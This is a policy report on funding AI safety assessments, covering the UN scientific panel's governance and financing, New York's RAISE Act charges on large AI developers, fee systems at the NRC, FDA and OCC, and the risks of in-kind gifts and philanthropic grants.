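Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, recommended giving governments a formal role. The Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three years. The council would approve the experts, make recommendations on the budget and approve the final report. A separate committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write the report, with help from four working groups.

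The council would decide by a two-thirds majority, on the grounds that the IPCC's practice of seeking consensus is too slow for a yearly report. Changing the experts' wording would take 27 of the 40 states, and any state could add a dissenting footnote. This sensibly stops one government from holding up the text. But publishing the whole report would need the same majority, so 14 states could block it, which is a real danger if a chapter embarrasses several governments.

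Morse and her co-authors also wanted an established institution to support each working group. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's development programme could each support one, and the UK's AI Security Institute could support the group on capabilities and risks. Such institutions keep their records and experienced staff when the experts' terms end. They also cover part of the cost in kind. Britain's involvement would have made it easier to combine the UN report with the *International AI Safety Report*, which might have saved some experts from working on both.

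The Assembly chose a simpler design, with 40 individual experts and no council of states. Governments can question the co-chairs up to twice a year but cannot edit the findings. This protects the science better than the Oxford proposal would have. It also leaves no group of governments responsible for raising money, and Gill's office lists two people for fundraising and logistics combined. A small finance board of contributing states could take on fundraising, provided its rules barred it from seeing drafts.

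### The sceptical case

In an article published before the UN had chosen the panel's members, AEI doubts that the project can work. It argues that consensus bodies move too slowly for a technology that changes this fast. It adds that the UN can't enforce its decisions, and that any resolution will be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulls back. The UN's work depends on members' money, above all American money, and "producing reports isn't cheap" even with unpaid authors. Experts in poorer countries may be unable to spare the time. AEI also suspects that the UN's development goals will make the purpose of the work less clear.

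The panel has partly answered the first point by producing a substantial report in four months. But that report was preliminary, and Bengio warned that published research will always lag behind the technology. The argument about enforcement matters more for treaties than for a scientific report, which governments can use without anyone forcing them to.

AEI was right that money would be a problem, although the panel produced its first report without any known contribution from the US government. Replacing US money left the panel dependent on a handful of donors, who can stop giving whenever they like. AEI's strongest point is about unpaid experts, since few employers in poorer countries can spare someone for three meetings a week. Paying half the panel $1,000 a day for 30 days would cost $600,000 a year and would do more for fair representation than another round of nominations.

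### Combining dues and donations

Assessed contributions suit costs that recur every year, because a government that stops paying breaks an obligation. But they are slow to arrange, and the UN's cash shortage shows that some governments break that obligation anyway. Voluntary contributions arrive faster and can come from a few willing countries, but they tend to fall when those countries' budgets do. The experience of the IPCC and IPBES suggests that a fund that relies only on voluntary contributions needs a large reserve.

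A mix of money from the UN's regular budget and a pooled fund would probably serve the AI panel best. The regular budget could pay for a permanent secretariat, at $4.5 million a year in the illustrative budget, or about 0.13% of the UN's planned spending for 2026. The pooled fund could cover the other $5.5 million, for meetings, review, data and publication. Donors would pledge for three years at a time, to match the panel members' terms, and none would supply more than a fifth.

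If the United States then withheld its $990,000 share of the secretariat's cost and the largest donor withdrew its $1.1 million in the same year, the panel would still have about $7.9 million. A reserve of $2 million, built up over the first few years, would cover almost all of the loss for a year while the finance board looked for a replacement.

The General Assembly would first have to replace the phrase in paragraph 10 with an appropriation. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority if they come to a vote, so the United States could oppose the change but not veto it. The best opportunity is late 2027, when governments will review the wider digital agreement that led to the panel, negotiate the 2028 budget and set a new scale of assessments for the following three years.

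## Charging AI developers, and accepting gifts in kind

Governments could also charge the companies whose systems the assessment covers. The largest AI developers could easily afford a $10 million report, and their products are the reason for writing it. But they also have the most at stake in its findings.

### Designing a compulsory fee

Legislators first have to choose what to base the fee on. A flat fee is easy to collect, but a company with $600 million in revenue pays as much as one with $60 billion. A revenue-based fee reflects what each company can afford, although a large corporate group can dispute how much of its income comes from AI. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a better guide to which models need assessing. However, officials would depend mainly on the developers' own figures, and a company that found a way to train an equally dangerous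 model with less compute would pay less.

The legislature can set the fee rate itself or let an agency divide its costs among the payers each year. Either way, US federal agencies must pass the fees to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep the money, and many that keep it still need an appropriation to spend it.

A federal agency would probably need a new law to charge for a public synthesis. A 1952 statute lets agencies charge for services, but in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) the Supreme Court limited those charges to the value the payer receives. A developer benefits from a private test of its model, while a public report mostly benefits other people.

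### New York's charge on large developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act includes a charge of this kind. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer it.

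Under section 1428, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs. The law calls these charges "assessments", but they are unrelated to safety assessments. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

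The statute doesn't specify whether the "pro rata" shares are in proportion to revenue, compute or another measure. DIGIT can make rules to carry out the Act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), so the state could settle the question by regulation. The department already bills the banks and insurers it supervises, so it has experience with such charges.

The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If the department recovered all of this equally from five developers, each would pay about $2.1 million. The state constitution bars spending from the treasury without an appropriation, so the legislature could limit the office's budget even if developers covered its full cost.

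A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it doesn't pay, the office can hold a hearing and levy an amount equal to the unpaid charge. A missing or false disclosure can cost another $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The ban on operating is the stronger threat, because that sum is less than 0.1% of any large developer's annual revenue.

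In return, the public gets a fairly modest annual report. From 1 January 2028, the office must report on the safety incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and combined form, and on any changes it recommends to the Act. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) shows that the report must also cover relevant developments and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". An ambitious director could use that last clause to write a broad assessment, but a few pages could be enough to comply.

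Large developers must send the office risk summaries like those California requires, which will give it useful evidence that outsiders lack. The summaries are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the office's annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* calls the report public, but the statute only requires the office to send it to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees.

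The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. A state spokeswoman gave no details of how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week after the launch, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws. Section 1428 takes effect on 1 January, so developers owe nothing under it yet. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that file, which should show how many will share the cost.

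PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that New York lawmakers are considering a wider law, "RAISE Act 2.0", which would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would include well-funded companies with little revenue. If the state divided its costs among developers by revenue alone, these companies would pay almost nothing despite counting as large.

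### What older fee systems show

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have for decades charged the industries they regulate. They combine charges for particular pieces of work with annual fees that pay for permanent staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also charges fees but, unlike the other two, can spend them without an appropriation from Congress.

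| System | Who pays, and for what | Who sets the amount | Appropriation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers, in shares of the state's costs | Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| NRC | Reactor owners and other licensees, by the hour and by the year | NRC, by a yearly rule based on the budget Congress approves | Yes |
| FDA drug fees | Drug companies, per application and per marketed product | Congress, for five years at a time; FDA calculates the yearly rates | Yes, but unspent fees remain available |
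| OCC | National banks, mainly according to their assets | OCC | No |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2025, and fees covered more than four fifths of it. The owner of an operating power reactor paid a little over $5 million a year, plus hourly charges for reviews and inspections. Congress excludes some work from the fees, including developing rules for advanced reactors, because it would be unfair to make existing plants pay for their future competitors.

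The number of US power reactors fell from 104 at the start of 2013 to 92 in 2022, leaving fewer owners to share the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fixed costs. The industry complained, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for operating reactors. A fee on AI developers could face the same pressure if one or two mergers left fewer companies to share the cost.

In fiscal 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for a new drug application with clinical data, and an annual fee of about $442,000 for each product in its fee programme. Since the number of applications varies, Congress changed the formula in 2017 so that the annual fees bring in 80% of the fee revenue. Model releases are at least as irregular, so an AI assessment that relied on a fee per model would have trouble keeping its staff between releases.

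Fees have not protected the FDA from politics. During the autumn 2025 government shutdown, it could use fees left over from earlier years but could not accept new applications that required a fee. Earlier that year, its parent department had announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers. The FDA's authority to collect the drug fees also expires at the end of September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

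The OCC has much more control over its money and has built up a surplus well beyond its needs. It will cut its main rates by 25% for 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026). An AI office with the same control could keep operating even if a budget committee opposed it, but legislators would lose their easiest way to correct an overcharge.

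Drug companies negotiate with the FDA every five years over what the agency will do with their fees, including how quickly it will review applications. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter and his colleagues made corrections but stood by their main finding. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in the same year that faster access to drugs had saved at least 140,000 life-years, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

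Both findings may be right, since a faster review can help most patients and still miss some dangerous drugs. They concern the deadlines that came with the fees, so they don't show that the payments themselves made reviewers lenient. The danger for an AI assessment is that developers would offer to pay more for shorter tests.

Banking provides a clearer warning about relying on one company for fees. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, in the years before the bank failed in 2008. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had identified serious problems at the bank for years without forcing it to fix them. The bank's fees may have been only one reason for this, but the largest AI developer would probably supply a much bigger share of its assessor's fee revenue.

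### Raising $10 million from five developers

Suppose five developers have to fund the $10 million synthesis. Developers A and B belong to large technology groups that earn most of their money outside AI, while C, D and E sell only AI. The revenues below are invented and are in billions of dollars. The fees are in millions, and some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Developer | Group revenue | AI revenue | Equal fee | Fee by group revenue | Fee by AI revenue |
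|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 2.00 | 5.71 | 2.67 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.86 | 0.67 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 3.33 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 2.00 | 0.57 | 2.67 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **700** | **150** | **10.00** | **10.00** | **10.00** |
| Share paid by the two largest payers | | | 40% | 86% | 60% |
| Loss if the largest payer leaves | | | 2.00 | 5.71 | 3.33 |
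| Rise for those who stay | | | 25% | 133% | 50% |

Basing fees on group revenue would make A pay eight times as much as C, although C has the larger AI business. It would also leave the assessment with less than half its budget if A left. Using AI revenue gives a fairer result, but companies would have to separate it from their other revenue in a way auditors could check. This would be difficult for products such as a search engine that shows an AI summary at the top of the page.

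The charges are too small to drive developers away. Under the AI revenue formula, they total less than 0.01% of the developers' combined AI revenue. A company is more likely to leave a jurisdiction because of the safety duties or the penalties, and leaving New York would mean giving up a large market. A merger or a year of revenue below the threshold could also remove a payer. If Congress overrode state AI laws, New York could lose all its payers at once.

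Equal fees are the most stable of the three. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay $2 million, but the same fee would be 0.4% of revenue for a company just above New York's threshold, which is harder to justify. As with the six agencies, a mixed formula would be a sensible compromise. Each company would pay a small flat fee plus a share based on its AI revenue. The state should also keep a reserve large enough to replace the largest payer's fees for a year.

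### Model access, computing and borrowed staff

Companies can also help without paying money. In the illustrative testing budget, computing and model use for eight models cost $6.1 million a year. Free use of two of those models from one company would save about $1.5 million, and borrowing two specialists would save another $700,000.

Free computing can distort coverage. Testers with credits from one company can afford more runs on its models than on a rival's, and may therefore find more of its faults. They may also build their tools around that company's system, which makes it expensive to switch if the credits stop. Money can replace lost credits, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. A developer that disliked one edition could therefore seriously damage the next by withholding access, even if it didn't withdraw any funding.

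New York State has launched a testing center, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute to its work, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The RAISE Act will increase those disclosures but won't give the center access to unreleased models.

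Staff on loan from a developer know how its systems work and can save testers weeks of guessing. But they expect to return to their employer and may see a competitor's secrets in the meantime. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations, but not from companies. Another law generally bars a private employer from topping up a federal employee's salary for government work. It would usually be safer to hire such people for a fixed term, have them sell their shares and keep them away from their former employer's models.

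Outsiders can judge these arrangements only if the terms are public. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the mathematics test FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a strong result on the test. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted it should have pushed for more openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Even if OpenAI never misused its access, the secrecy gave people a good reason to doubt the score.

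The producer of a public assessment should publish each agreement to accept a gift in kind, with the gift's estimated value, how long it lasts and what the company asked for in return. A company can reasonably ask to see the draft so that it can correct factual errors and point out security risks. It should have a fixed number of days to comment, and the producer should publish the comments. The agreement should state that the company can't delay publication or approve the findings. If a developer withdraws access, the next edition should name the developer and list the tests that the producer couldn't run.

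### Philanthropic grants

The Binghamton center began with $25 million from the state and a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg (State University of New York, 2026). It will also use Empire AI, a shared computing system with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment (Diario Libre, *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad*, 2026). The gift has allowed New York to start independent research before collecting any fees from developers.

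The gift makes up 55% of the center's initial funding. If the center invested the whole $55 million and spent 4% a year, the resulting $2.2 million a year would pay for about six testing specialists at the rates in the illustrative budget. If it spent the money over five years, it would have $11 million a year and then need a new source. A large grant can build an institution quickly, but a recurring report needs funding for every edition.

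A foundation's money carries less risk than a developer's because a foundation has no product for the assessment to criticise. But donors often have strong views about which AI risks matter. A foundation concerned about extinction might offer to fund a chapter on losing control of AI, while another might pay only for work on discrimination. The producers would find such offers hard to refuse, and readers could mistake the donors' priorities for the state of the evidence. The center will also work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so its donors' AI investments should be public too.

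Grants should go to the assessment as a whole, and no donor should be able to choose authors or chapters. The one-fifth cap that would suit the UN panel's donors would also work here, with gifts in kind counted at their market price. The producer could exempt a start-up grant for the first few years if it published a date by which the cap would apply. The cap doesn't suit compulsory fees, because with only five payers it would make each pay exactly a fifth, whatever the fee formula.

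### The case for fees and the case for taxation

Charging developers is fair because they profit from the systems the government has to examine. Their fees can also rise as the number of models and the cost of testing grow, whereas CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years. A legislator who opposes new spending may still accept a charge on a few very rich companies.

General taxation is a better way to fund a public synthesis than charging developers. Hospitals, schools, voters and foreign governments can all use the synthesis, and $10 million is about three cents per person in the United States. If developers paid for it, critics could accuse the industry of buying a favourable report, and developers could accuse the producer of exaggerating risks to justify its fees, and either accusation could do damage without much evidence.

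The best arrangement is probably to pay for the synthesis from taxes and charge developers for testing. In the illustrative budget, taxpayers would pay $10 million and developers $23.6 million. The statute should contain the fee formula, and developers should have no more say over the tests than anyone else who responds to a public consultation. The statute should also stop the legislature from using fees to replace tax money. The FDA can collect its drug fees only if Congress keeps its funding for drug reviews above a minimum, and an AI law could protect the synthesis in the same way.
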